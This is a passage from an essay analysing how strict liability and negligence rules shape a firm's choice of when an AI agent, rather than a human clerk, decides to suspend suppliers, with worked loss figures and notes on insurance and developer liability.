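| Strict liability for the agent's errors only | €1,000 | €50 | 0.979 |

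Without liability, the group ignores the supplier's 950-euro loss and lets the agent act when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Negligence and strict liability both raise the threshold to 0.96, which minimizes the combined cost to all parties. Economists have long known that the two rules can lead to the same level of care if courts set the negligence standard correctly.

Strict liability and negligence differ in who bears the remaining losses. If p is 0.97, the expected loss from a decision is 30 euros. The group bears all of it under strict liability, but only 1.50 euros under negligence, with suppliers bearing the other 28.50. If each decision earns the group 10 euros, it would stop using the agent under strict liability but keep it running under negligence, even though the total expected loss is three times the gain. The two rules can therefore lead to different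 decisions about whether to use the agent at all, even when they produce the same threshold.

Courts also can't easily measure p and q, so in a negligence case they are likely to look for visible signs of care, of which human approval is the most visible. A group that fears a lawsuit might send every case to the clerk and leave her 48 seconds for each, which would look careful but catch few errors. Under strict liability, the group gains nothing by looking careful, but it does benefit from any check that prevents errors, including checks that the supplier's lawyers would never think to ask about. Human approval may also not be possible everywhere. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human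 supervision.

The main danger of strict liability is that, if it applies only to AI, the group has a reason to use the clerk even when she is worse than the agent. In the last row of the table, where q is 0.90 and p is 0.95, the expected total loss is 50 euros if the agent decides and 120 if the clerk does, including the cost of her time. But the group would pay only 25 euros of the clerk's total and all 50 of the agent's, so it would ask her. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the group liable for wrongful suspensions whoever made the decision.

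Strict liability does little to deter a company that can't pay a large claim, so it may need compulsory insurance. It may also discourage organizations from deploying useful agents if most of the benefits go to other people. But the losses from decisions that an organization makes by the thousand are fairly predictable and easy to insure, and the moral argument that the organization should bear the residual risk of its threshold supports strict liability for them. Negligence seems more suitable for rare decisions with unpredictable losses.

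Incentives also depend on which company is strictly liable. If only the developer has to pay, the group's own loss is again 50 euros and its preferred threshold falls back to 0.58, unless the developer restricts the setting or charges more for risky use. If only the group has to pay, it will choose the threshold carefully, but the developer has less reason to look for hidden defects. The law could give the supplier a claim against the group and let the group recover the cost of defects from the developer. A contract that makes the customer solely responsible would remove the group's right to recover that cost.
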